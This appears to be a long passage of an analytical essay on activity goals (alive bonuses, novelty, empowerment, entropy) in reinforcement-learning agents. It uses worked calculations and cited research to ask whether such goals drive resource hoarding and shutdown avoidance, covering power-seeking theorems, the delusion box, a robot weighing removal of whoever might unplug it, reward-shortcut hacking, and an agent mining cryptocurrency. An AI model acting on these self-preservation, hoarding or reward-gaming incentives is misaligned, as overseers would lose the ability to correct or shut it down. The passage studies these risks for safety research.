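An agent could live much longer in this world than the maximum-occupancy agent did. The strictest active-inference agent survived for 4,883 steps on average by spending 99.8% of its time at one source. The most random one lasted 539 steps, and the one that matched the maximum-occupancy agent's lifespan was close to that end of the range. The maximum-occupancy agent thus gave up a good deal of safety for variety. Its goal makes survival useful but doesn't make the agent as cautious as possible.

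Survival also depends on the value the researchers give to death. They set it to zero for the maximum-occupancy agent, whose living states all have positive value. When they tried zero for active-inference agents, whose objective counts penalties, the less strict ones preferred being nearly dead to being well fed. A large penalty for death made the agents so cautious that they hardly explored, so the researchers chose a value in between.

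Kiefer objects to giving death a value of zero. In physics, a living body is unusually ordered and becomes more disordered after death. If all disorder counts, death "ought to be *attractive*" to an agent that maximises entropy. The agent avoids death only because the model separates the agent's actions from the rest of the world and gives the dead agent a single action. This is a good reason not to treat the survival instinct as a law of nature. The objection is weaker against the version with β = 0, where disorder in the world is not rewarded and a switched-off machine makes no more choices. With β above zero, an agent could prefer to die if its death caused enough unpredictable change to outweigh the loss of its own actions.

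### Entropy in the training of language models

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning, the model often settles on a narrow range of answers too early and stops finding better ones. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that this "entropy collapse" may be one of the central challenges in scaling up this training.

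One remedy is to add a bonus to the training objective for the entropy of the model's token choices. *PAEC* (2026) describes this alongside methods that change how strongly training adjusts particular tokens. Developers disagree about whether they need the bonus, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds strong results both with and without it. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), giving the bonus a fixed weight isn't enough to prevent the collapse.

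Too much entropy is also more harmful for a language model than for a robot in a small room. At each step, a language model has a huge number of possible tokens, most of which make no sense in context. *TRE* (2026) argues that the usual bonus moves probability to these invalid tokens and that the errors build up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the reasoning, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of avoiding this, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that a bonus weight of 0.05 destabilised training, and shows that a bonus can push a model to choose tokens uniformly at random.

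These papers study exploration and accuracy, but the earlier calculation suggests that such bonuses could also make a model less likely to stop. A model ends its response by producing a special token. If developers included entropy in the return, each further token would add to the return, and ending the response would give up any later bonus. With a weight of 0.001 and an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token, 2,000 tokens of padding would add 0.6 to the return, ignoring discounting. That is large compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so training could favour rambling.

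If the entropy bonus enters only the update, it gives no credit to an earlier token for keeping the response going. It can still change the probability of stopping at a particular point, lowering it where the model was almost certain to stop and raising it slightly where the model was almost certain to continue. So this use of entropy doesn't imply an incentive to stay active. Even the incentive to ramble would be about response length during training, and a model that had learned to write long answers might not resist being switched off after them.

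## Whether activity goals lead to gathering resources and avoiding shutdown

All four families of activity goal give an agent some reason to stay active. Critics of these goals think such an agent will also collect energy, money and computing power, and will resist people who try to switch it off. Their conclusion depends on four premises.

### The premises and the objections to them

1. The agent holds the activity goal as a drive. Training with a bonus may not produce one, and slow learning alone could explain why the two-legged robot went on doing the splits. On the other hand, some agents plan with the activity goal directly, as the agents in the four rooms did, and for them the premise is true by design. For agents that learn from reward, researchers have to test it case by case.

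2. More time and more resources allow more activity. Time does, for any goal that never runs dry. Resources are more doubtful, because a robot paid per step can stay on for ever with a single charger. But that assumes the charger never breaks. If it might, a spare is worth having.

3. The agent plans far enough ahead for later activity to count. Many agents don't. At γ = 0.9, the robot rewarded for surprise let its battery run out in front of the screen. It would be unwise to rely on this, though. Short-sighted agents are also bad at long tasks, so developers have a commercial reason to make their agents look further ahead.

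4. No cheaper source of satisfaction is at hand. An agent that can get everything it wants from a noisy screen or a two-square loop has no use for a power station. It may still want to make sure that nobody takes the screen away.

An agent that meets all four conditions has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. An agent can have reason to avoid shutdown without meeting all four, because even one that can satisfy its goal with few resources would lose that ability if someone switched it off.

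### What a trip to the charger costs

Suppose a robot has a task that takes 20 steps and a battery that lasts for 25. Charging the battery requires a 10-step detour. The robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Its return is about 0.83 if it goes straight to work and about 0.75 if it charges first. The detour reduces the return by nearly 10%, so it is worthwhile only if the estimated chance that the battery will fail before the robot finishes is about 10% or more.

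If the same robot has no task and gets a reward of 1 for each step it is active, it loses no reward by going to the charger, because the 10-step walk earns 10, the same as any other activity. Its return is about 22 if it never charges and 100 if it keeps recharging forever.

The second premise looked weakest on the point of surplus, so suppose that chargers can fail. Each one has a 1% chance of breaking permanently at every step, and the robot stays on as long as at least one works. Leaving aside the time it spends walking between them, its return is:

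| Working chargers at the start | Return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 |
| 3 | 75 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 5 | 83 |
| A supply that never fails | 100 |

Each extra charger helps less than the one before, but it always helps a little, and fetching one has no downside, so the robot has a reason to keep collecting them. A robot with a 20-step task might take one spare but would have no reason to take a fifth.

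This calculation changes if people might switch a robot off for hoarding. A robot with four chargers does better to leave a fifth alone if taking it carries more than about a 4% risk of being switched off. Hoarding therefore helps an agent only when it is unlikely to lead to shutdown, though this limit would not apply to an agent strong enough to ignore people's objections.

Only an agent with an alive bonus loses no reward by going to the charger. An agent rewarded for varied behaviour has to follow a more or less fixed route there. With four actions to choose from, it gives up about 6.9 nats of entropy over five forced moves. It will accept that loss to avoid running out of energy, but perhaps not for a small gain in safety. An agent rewarded for novelty gets little or no reward on a route it has already walked many times.

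### Cheap satisfaction still needs a guard

A robot rewarded for surprise needs hardly any energy or equipment if it can watch a source of noise, but it still has a conflict with whoever might unplug it. Suppose it gets 4 bits of reward per step from a screen showing noise in its room. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a secure power supply, watching forever is worth 400 bits. If there is a 1% chance at each step that someone unplugs the robot for good, watching is worth only 201 bits. The robot would gain by leaving the screen for up to 34 steps, without reward and at the same risk of being unplugged, if it could then remove the threat permanently.

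In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered ideal agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own inputs. An agent that maximises reward will use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it averages 0.5 per step without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that seeks a fixed goal will also use the box, as will one that seeks correct predictions.

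They then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In their example, the only alternative program is a "simpleton" that always sets the input to zero. The agent now gets a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its original program is intact. Success is defined the same way for an agent whose only goal is to survive, so the two behave identically. An agent that began with an ordinary reward ends up acting as though it had an activity goal, because it found a way to get the reward with almost no effort.

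The equivalence holds for that special case and for an agent with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau describe their results as arguments more than rigorous proofs. They also leave open how such an agent would protect itself. They mention that the goal-seeking agent could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, which would affect everyone else very differently. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) are more pessimistic. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, they argue that reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to gain arbitrary power so that it can intervene in its own reward.

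An agent can satisfy an activity goal with few resources, which is a good reason to doubt that it will take over a country's power grid to keep itself busy. But this gives little reason to doubt that it will resist shutdown, and the resources it needs for that depend on how determined and capable the people trying to shut it down are.

### What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Much of the debate about shutdown refers to a set of theorems by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

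POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the best return available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that leads only to itself has a power of 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

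Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how many shuffles favour each outcome. Suppose the nine squares of the delivery robot's room, including the off switch, each have a different reward, and the robot has unlimited battery. To maximise its average reward over an endless run, the robot should go to the square with the highest reward and stay there. That square is the off switch in one ninth of the shuffles, so the robot avoids the off switch in the other eight ninths.

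The general theorem applies to any single state where an agent could remain, so the robot also ends up at the charger in only one ninth of the shuffles. But it can cross the charger on its way to another square, whereas the off switch ends the trip. For that reason, Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The result doesn't depend on the robot preferring to keep moving, because in every one of these shuffles it walks to the square with the highest reward and stays there.

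The theorems also aren't about activity goals in particular. An alive bonus gives a reward of 1 on every square except the off switch, which gives 0, so we don't need to count anything to see that the robot will avoid the switch. A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, while the rewards in the theorems depend only on the current state. A designer could include the visit counts in the state, but that would make the number of states infinite, and the theorems cover only a finite number.

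The result on shutdown also applies only to policies that maximise average reward perfectly. A related result, that keeping options open tends to be optimal, holds for every discount factor, but only if the futures available after one choice contain an exact copy of those available after the other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later extended the theory to agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. The step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources is a conjecture in the original paper.

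Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the conclusions people draw from them. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. For example, most people find money useful and try to earn some, but very few rob banks, because they also care about other things.

His best objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and it is unclear why anyone should care what it would do if those values were shuffled. Someone who meets an old woman in the street could help her across, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values that a decent person gives these four outcomes would favour one of the crimes, but it doesn't follow that the person was lucky to turn out decent. To predict what a trained agent will do, one needs to know which goals training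 tends to produce, and counting shuffles doesn't show that. Turner and colleagues partly concede this when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

The objection succeeds against a general forecast about all agents, but not against the case of an agent driven by an alive bonus, because that agent's reason to avoid shutdown comes from its actual goal. Thorstad's point about degree still applies, since the robot with spare chargers seeks more resources than it strictly needs, but far fewer than all of them.

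Thorstad also proposes solving the problem by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. The agent can move from any of these states to any other in one step, but does nothing in them except, for example, count sheep. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would then favour Dreamland. If defenders of the theorems reply that a clever agent would see all those states as much the same, they give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

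The proposal may work better for activity goals than for the goals Thorstad had in mind. An agent that wants varied action doesn't care what its actions bring about, unlike one that wants parcels on shelves and has no interest in sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, choosing among them at random yields 6.9 nats per step, compared with 1.39 in a room with four actions. But a real Dreamland would run on a computer that people could turn off. In Thorstad's model, the agent can't affect the outside world after entering Dreamland, so it has a reason to secure the power supply first.

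### Power sought for its own sake

In the theorems, power is a means to reward, but Turner also describes agents that come to value power for itself. In one of two scenarios in his dissertation, developers reward agents only for completing tasks, but the agents learn an objective that prioritizes staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AIs, because such actions had helped them during training. He adds that the scenario is "implausibly specific" and probably won't happen exactly as described.

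Many tasks go better with more money, wider access or more computing time. Training that rewards success therefore strengthens whatever led the agent to gather these things, across tasks that otherwise have little in common. The agent could then keep gathering them even when doing so serves no purpose. If so, developers who never used an activity bonus could still end up with an agent that has an activity goal.

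It is unclear whether this differs from ordinary prudence. A careful engineer books slightly more computing time than a job requires because jobs overrun, so a research agent that always does the same isn't necessarily greedy. The two motives can be told apart only when the extra resources can't serve any task. An agent that treats resources as a means should stop collecting them after its last job and return the surplus when asked. An agent that values resources for their own sake would do neither, unless it was trying to hide that motive.

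No experiment described so far makes that comparison. The agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba Cloud gathered resources that its task didn't need, but nobody established why. Hayashi and Takahashi argue theoretically that a drive to gather resources could arise, but their argument relies on an unproved step. The hypothesis is plausible for agents trained on many tasks that reward gathering resources, but it is still a conjecture.

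### Whether a curious AI would keep people

Some people hope that an activity goal would make an AI safer. When Elon Musk launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he proposed making its systems maximally curious and truthful. He argued that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that people were probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together.

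Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but this rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity flourish and use the other half as a control group. It could also lose interest, as scientists did after building colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to less pleasant experiments.

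He also doubts that keeping society intact is an efficient way to study people. An AI might learn the basic principles by dissecting a few thousand of them, then run simulations that need few resources. He predicts that it would eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator, but he offers this claim about resource acquisition as a guess, accompanied by a joke. His objections show that Musk's conclusion doesn't follow, but they don't show that a curious AI would destroy us.

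The main weakness in Musk's argument is that it compares people with lifeless planets. An agent deciding what to do with the Earth would compare what it could learn from people with what it could learn by using the same matter and energy for something else, such as simulated societies or creatures that don't exist yet. It might learn more from those alternatives even if people are the most interesting thing in the solar system today.

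The definition of "interesting" also matters. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) separates entropy-seeking agents, whose goal is surprise, from information-seeking agents, whose goal is information gain. An entropy-seeking agent would choose to watch television static over any person. In a demonstration from *AIXIjs* (2017), agents of both types started next to a tile that gave off random signals. The entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the tile, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally.

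The information-seeking type comes closest to an AI that wants to understand the universe. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* introduced an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Orseau explains in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that such an agent can't cheat by manipulating its surroundings, since it would already know anything it put there. Consistent with this, Ring and Orseau found that only this agent, out of their four, would not rely on the delusion box. So there is a respectable argument for one part of Musk's view, that an agent seeking knowledge has reason to avoid deceiving itself.

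Orseau's original agent could mistake noise for information and watch a noisy television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) describes a later version that does not count noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape. Permanent shutdown is such a trap for an agent that still has something to learn. Ring and Orseau also expect a knowledge-seeking agent to protect itself, and they remark that the threat of death makes it more timid, though nothing in its goal protects anyone else.

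A curious agent has one reason to leave people alone, because destroying something it hasn't studied loses information. The strength of that reason depends on what the agent could learn by other means. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a source that yields 1 bit per step forever is worth 100 bits, so the agent does better to take the source apart if that would yield more than 100 bits at once. The yield from watching also tends to fall as the agent learns, which lowers this threshold, and a complete recording would remove the reason altogether. However, human society keeps changing and might yield new information for a very long time. Whether the agent would leave people alone would therefore depend on quantities that nobody knows, so its curiosity is a poor basis for a safeguard.

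The event in Cohen and colleagues' theorem about exploration could be the death of every human. Under their assumptions, an agent with the strong guarantee will either cause this or permanently lose any recognisable opportunity to do so. A merely curious agent needn't explore that thoroughly, but one that did would be safe only if people had permanently prevented it from running the worst experiments.

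Alexander also objects on practical grounds that developers can reward an AI for acts that look curious, but can't be sure which version of curiosity it learns. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore jungles and icy moons during training, and later prefer an empty solar system because it would be easier to know completely. He also notes that developers could tell an AI trained to follow orders to try being curious and then tell it to stop, but wouldn't have that option if curiosity were the AI's only goal from the start.

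Musk has since changed the emphasis. In PolitiQuote's transcript *Elon Musk Discusses Robotics and Innovation with President Trump and Saudi Royalty*, he gives xAI's goal as a "maximally truth seeking AI" that would help to understand the universe. In an undated quotation on Quotewise, he asserts that an AI that cares about truth, curiosity and beauty "will care about us". He also says there that curiosity "will foster humanity", which repeats the original claim without answering the objections to it.

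Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of xAI, concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seems so concerned about whether humans survive, provided that the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz also reports that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there. If this unsympathetic summary is accurate, Musk used to value curiosity in AIs as a way to protect people and now thinks it is worth having even if AIs replace them.

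### The four families compared

The table assumes an agent that holds the goal as a drive and pursues it competently. "Derived" means the behaviour follows from the goal by calculation. "Observed" means researchers have seen it in trained or simulated agents. "Conjectured" means people have argued for it without support from such calculations or observations.

| Goal | Survival | Resource acquisition | Restlessness |
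|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on (alive bonus) | Derived: avoids shutdown. Observed: learns to live longer in a small grid world | Derived: collects spares if supplies can fail | Derived: none, since it can wait at a charger |
| Novelty | Derived: depends on the measure and on how far ahead the agent plans. Observed: avoids dying in games where death leads back to familiar scenes | Conjectured: takes equipment and energy for new experiments | Derived: endless beside noise if the reward is for surprise, but ends if it is for information. Observed: prolonged Pong rallies and play with skulls |
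| Control | Derived: avoids shutdown, which scores zero. Observed: a simulated robot prefers to avoid a person whose approach would stop it | Derived: takes a key and keeps it. Conjectured: seeks extra computers or a better body | Derived: none, since it can hold its options without using them |
| Varied behaviour | Derived: avoids shutdown if only its own actions count, though never with certainty. Observed: heads for food when its energy is low | Derived: collects spares if they add more than the trip costs. Conjectured: accumulates far beyond that | Derived: never settles, since repeating one action scores zero. Observed: roams all four rooms |

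## Whether an agent needs a drive to explore

Since activity goals can give an agent reasons to hoard chargers and guard its power supply, developers might prefer to leave them out. Some researchers think an agent without them would be too incurious to be useful. An agent has to try unfamiliar things to learn, but researchers disagree about whether it needs a drive to do so or whether the task reward is reason enough.

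### What an ideal planner does

An agent that plans perfectly needs no drive to explore. It explores when the value of information, the expected task reward it gains by knowing something before acting, is greater than the reward it gives up to find out. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a one in ten chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Moving between the plants takes one step and has a reward of −5, and the caterpillar can find out what the bush offers only by trying to eat there.

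With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. Checking the bush first is worth

−5 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374) ≈ 600.

Here 3,000 is the return from eating at a rich bush forever, and 374 is the return from finding it bare and going back to the weed for good. The caterpillar should therefore check the bush, even though it will probably find nothing.

We can use the same figures to separate the value of the information from the loss in getting it. If the caterpillar could learn about the bush for free, its expected return would be 662.5, so the information is worth 242.5. A wasted trip loses it about 69, and nine trips in ten are wasted, so the average loss is about 62.5. Subtracting this from 242.5 leaves 180, which is also the difference between 420 and 600.

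A caterpillar that discounts the future more heavily should stay where it is:

| | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of knowing about the bush | 242.5 | 49 |
| Expected cost of checking | 62.5 | 53.5 |
| Return from staying on the weed | 420 | 105 |
| Return from checking first | 600 | 100.5 |

The caterpillar should stay put when γ is below the break-even point of about 0.815. Even at γ = 0.95, it should stay put if the chance of a rich bush is below about 2.8%. In both cases, a drive to explore would make it do worse.

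An ideal planner also ignores information it can't use. Lidayan and colleagues note that an agent may learn a lot from watching television, but that information has no value if it doesn't help the agent get more reward. Once the caterpillar has checked the bush, it never needs to check again.

### Curious behaviour without curiosity

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that an AI doesn't need to value discovery for its own sake in order to explore. To achieve difficult things, it must do much of what curiosity leads people to do, such as noticing when something surprises it and studying the surprise until it has a useful explanation. Soares compares this with survival. A robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid trucks so that it can deliver the coffee, without having any survival instinct.

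Soares claims that the need for curious behaviour doesn't establish a need for the drive, and the caterpillar example shows that he is right. He doesn't rule out that an AI would develop something like a human drive. Whether training tends to produce the behaviour without the drive is a separate question.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks agents learn in training to behave curiously only when doing so raises their reward. For that to happen, the environment must be too varied for the agent to memorise a solution, but not so changeable that whatever it learns is soon useless. The agent must also be able to remember what it learns, act on it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of exploring. On this account, plants are never curious because they couldn't do much with what they learned, and the old are less curious than the young because they have less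 time to benefit.

Branwen adds that many artificial agents don't face the constraints that made animals curious. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's hunting skills, whereas a robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network. A fleet of robots that pool their experience might not need individual curiosity either. Each could act as though one theory of the world were true, and the rest could learn from its success or failure.

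Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested two of these conditions, memory and a task that recurs. They trained a small language model to play a three-armed bandit, a gambling machine whose arms pay out with different probabilities. The model's only reward was the payout. The probabilities changed every 30 episodes on average. On a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and always choosing the best arm scores 1, the model scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that randomly draws an estimate of each arm's payout probability from a distribution based on past results and plays the arm with the highest estimate, scored 0.61.

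The agent's score fell to 0.04, no better than chance, when the probabilities changed after every episode, and to −0.05 when the researchers cut its memory from 1,024 tokens to 32. They found the same pattern in a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It scored 0.67 there with both conditions and about zero without either one.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Rentschler and Roberts mostly inferred exploration from reward, and when the task changes every episode, an agent that explores can't score better than one that doesn't. The training data also came from random actions, so the agent learned from exploration it hadn't chosen.

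The researchers had expected the agent to explore only if training made it value later episodes. But when they trained it to value only the current episode, it did about as well on the bandit and still scored 0.41 in the grid. They suggest that the network's estimates vary with its recent experience in a way that resembles Thompson sampling. If so, some of the exploration was a by-product of how the network works and had little to do with planning. Still, the agent did well without a novelty bonus.

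### Why limited learners get stuck

The ideal caterpillar takes into account that it will change its plan if the bush turns out to be bare. Lidayan and colleagues point out that many common learning algorithms don't do this, and model them as agents that plan as if their beliefs will never change. A caterpillar that plans this way compares staying on the weed forever, worth 420, with moving to the bush forever, worth 280, so it stays on the weed and never learns what the bush offers.

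A one-off novelty bonus of just over 140 for reaching the bush would change the caterpillar's decision. But the size of the bonus does not depend on the value of the information. At γ = 0.8, the same bonus would still send it to the bush, although an ideal planner would stay on the weed.

Agents with plenty of memory can get stuck too. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) used a bandit whose first arm always gives more reward than the average arm but less than the best one. Early in training, an agent that finds a better arm doesn't reliably go back to it. Trying other arms therefore lowers its total reward, and training teaches it to keep playing the first one, so it never gets the practice it needs to benefit from exploring. An agent trained on total reward scored 56, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling.

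Norman and Clune instead trained two policies and combined them afterwards. One was trained to maximize reward in the current episode, and the other to gather experience that helps the first do better. Together they scored 128. In a task where agents searched dark rooms for treasure, they scored 2.0, while a rival method with a fading novelty bonus scored −0.2. So in these tasks, training on total reward wasn't enough, and a novelty bonus didn't solve the problem. The exploring policy was rewarded only for information that proved useful, so it had no reason to watch a noisy screen.

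Rentschler and Roberts's agent may have avoided this trap because it learned from random actions, which kept sampling every arm no matter how badly the agent used the results.

### The case for building curiosity in

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, and Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, think a learner can't become capable without a built-in drive. Byrnes cites the success of novelty bonuses in the video game Montezuma's Revenge and notes that even very simple animals seem to have innate curiosity. He expects developers to write curiosity into the reward because their agents won't learn well in a complex environment without it.

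Cannell goes further, arguing that simple rewards such as the game score barely work even in Atari games, and that in more complex environments some form of curiosity or empowerment is both necessary and sufficient for a powerful agent. He claims sufficiency only for power, not for alignment. He would use such a drive to get learning started, but never as the agent's only or final goal.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about what a curious AI would study. Byrnes thinks curiosity alone wouldn't direct the AI towards any particular subject, so it might spend forever on the colours of pebbles or the patterns produced by a simple computer program. He would add a drive to pay attention to people. Cannell thinks empowerment avoids the problem because it rewards an agent for influencing the world, and people are a large part of what it can learn to influence.

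Evidence from games shows that a bonus can help an agent that starts from nothing. This evidence is less relevant to a language model, which starts with much of what people have already found out. Branwen argues that human records contain so much trial and error, including videos of idiotic stunts, that an AI may need to explore little on its own. Developers have also trained language models to reason well both with and without an entropy bonus, which is evidence against the claim that such a bonus is strictly necessary.

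Byrnes doesn't think curiosity makes an AI safer. If an AI wants to rescue someone from a burning house but is also curious about how people behave on fire, it has a reason to hesitate. He suggests that developers might be able to switch curiosity off once the AI understands itself well enough to see when it needs more information. People already seek information without curiosity when they read a very boring book because it will help them do something they care about. A chess program likewise needs no special drive to protect its queen, because it can learn what happens when it loses the queen.

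If Byrnes is right, much of the disagreement is about timing. Soares describes what an agent needs once it is capable, while Byrnes and Cannell describe how it becomes capable. But switching off an exploration bonus may not remove a drive the agent has already acquired, and some agents always have the limitation that made the drive useful.

### Rewards that make up for a limitation

Why would a designer reward an agent for anything other than the result the designer wants? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, answer this by separating the designer's measure of success, which they call fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. The optimal reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness:

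r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(history of an agent trained on r),

where F is fitness and the average runs over the environments the agent might face. Rewarding fitness directly is one of the options, so the optimal reward can't do worse than that, and it may do better.

In one experiment, an agent gained fitness only by eating, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards. The best ones penalised thirst, even though drinking didn't directly increase fitness, and a penalty of about 0.04 per step worked best. With a much larger penalty, the agent prioritised drinking so much that it didn't eat often enough. In another experiment, the agent could open boxes, but they contained no food for the first half of its life. The best reward encouraged it to open them anyway, so it had already learned to open them by the time food appeared.

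A later experiment gives the clearest example of a useful drive to explore. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm was hidden at the end of one of them, and each time the bird ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two. The bird couldn't see a worm until it reached it. The candidate rewards had the form

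a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards actions that the bird hasn't tried recently, and it never runs dry.

| What the reward favours | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird acts at random | 60.5 |
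| Mostly actions not tried recently (a = 0.147, b = 0.989) | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that acted at random. Its model of the world could not record which corridors it had already checked, so the bird kept expecting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The best reward made the bird search the corridors systematically, but this drive only partly made up for the limitation. A bird that remembered where it had looked could eat more than 1,000 worms in the same time, and rewarding it for eating would then be enough.

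Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. Whether Byrnes's suggestion of switching off curiosity would work therefore depends on the limitation. If an agent explores too little because it is inexperienced, the drive may become unnecessary as it learns. The bird's limitation is permanent, so without the drive it would probably get stuck again.

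*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) starts from the finding that a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. This is awkward for alignment because the difference helps in environments like the one used to choose the reward, but may not help in others.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether an agent needs a drive to explore. Metoyer searched for rewards based on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each event relieved a simulated need, and the agent was rewarded for the relief in addition to the task reward. The search used two tasks with locked doors. On a third task, not used in the search, agents learned better with the selected reward than with the task reward alone or a standard novelty bonus. However,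 only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve the third task reliably with the selected reward, compared with all 20 given a hand-made reward tied to the relevant key and door.

Metoyer then added a free action that reset every need to zero, so the agent could collect the reward for relief without doing anything useful. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, lower than with no added reward. The drive had helped in the world used for the search, which lacked this shortcut, so the search had not tested whether the drive would be safe once the shortcut was available.

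### Which kind of curiosity helps

Even if a limited learner needs a drive, it may not be obvious which one. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared six drives in simulated environments of about 100 states. Their agents had no task and built a model of the environment as they moved around. The researchers measured how quickly the agents found every state, how accurate their models became, and how evenly they divided their visits among the states.

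No drive was best at everything. Agents that sought information gain usually did best at finding states and building accurate models, while agents that sought novelty divided their visits most evenly. Novelty was among the best drives for finding new states when the states formed a line with many shortcuts back to one small room. It was among the worst when the states branched like a tree, because agents heading for unfamiliar states passed by actions they had never tried. Agents that sought surprise, or followed a version of the maximum occupancy principle, tended to linger in rooms where actions had random results.

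Agents that sought empowerment did poorly throughout, which counts against Cannell's hope that empowerment could drive early learning. They had to estimate their control from an incomplete model. That model treated an untried action as equally likely to lead anywhere, so unknown places seemed hard to control and the agents stayed in places they knew. Agents that already had an accurate model wouldn't have this problem, but they would have less need to explore.

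Gruaz and colleagues report that an equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures across 135 types of environment, and also did very well at collecting outside rewards. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly suggests that some of these drives could make up for one another's failures. The simulations are useful for choosing a drive, but they don't establish whether a more capable agent would need one, because the main comparison didn't include an agent that planned for the value of information in a task.

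### The dark room

A thought experiment about a dark room seems to show that an agent needs curiosity. Some theories hold that the brain works to minimise surprise. Critics object that a creature with this goal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing in the room would surprise it.

If the delivery robot loses one point for every bit of surprise, it does best by facing a blank wall, where nothing surprises it. It would also lose no points by switching itself off, so this goal fails the third test for an activity goal.

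A robot penalized for surprise may still have reason to act. In a room full of flickering screens, it would have reason to look for a quiet corner or cover the screens. Lidayan and colleagues explain that a penalty for surprise works well in dangerous environments, where unpredictable places are often harmful, and badly in safe ones.

Defenders of these theories reply that animals are built to expect food and warmth. If a creature's built-in expectations give hunger a probability of 1/1,024, each time step it spends hungry brings 10 bits of surprise, so it has a reason to leave the room and eat. But it can go back once it has eaten, because the expectation works like a thermostat's set temperature and doesn't make the creature curious.

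The thought experiment shows that an agent needs some reason to leave the room, but that reason doesn't have to be curiosity. For example, a robot might leave because it has a parcel to deliver.

### Boredom and the best option

In his essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers when an agent stops exploring. A rational agent explores to find the best option, then repeats that option once further search is no longer worthwhile. Humans, however, get bored of even the best option they have found.

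Imagine an agent that eats out every day in a city with an endless supply of restaurants. Each has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent learns it from one meal. The agent should stop searching when it finds a restaurant of quality z or higher, where

z = (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ.

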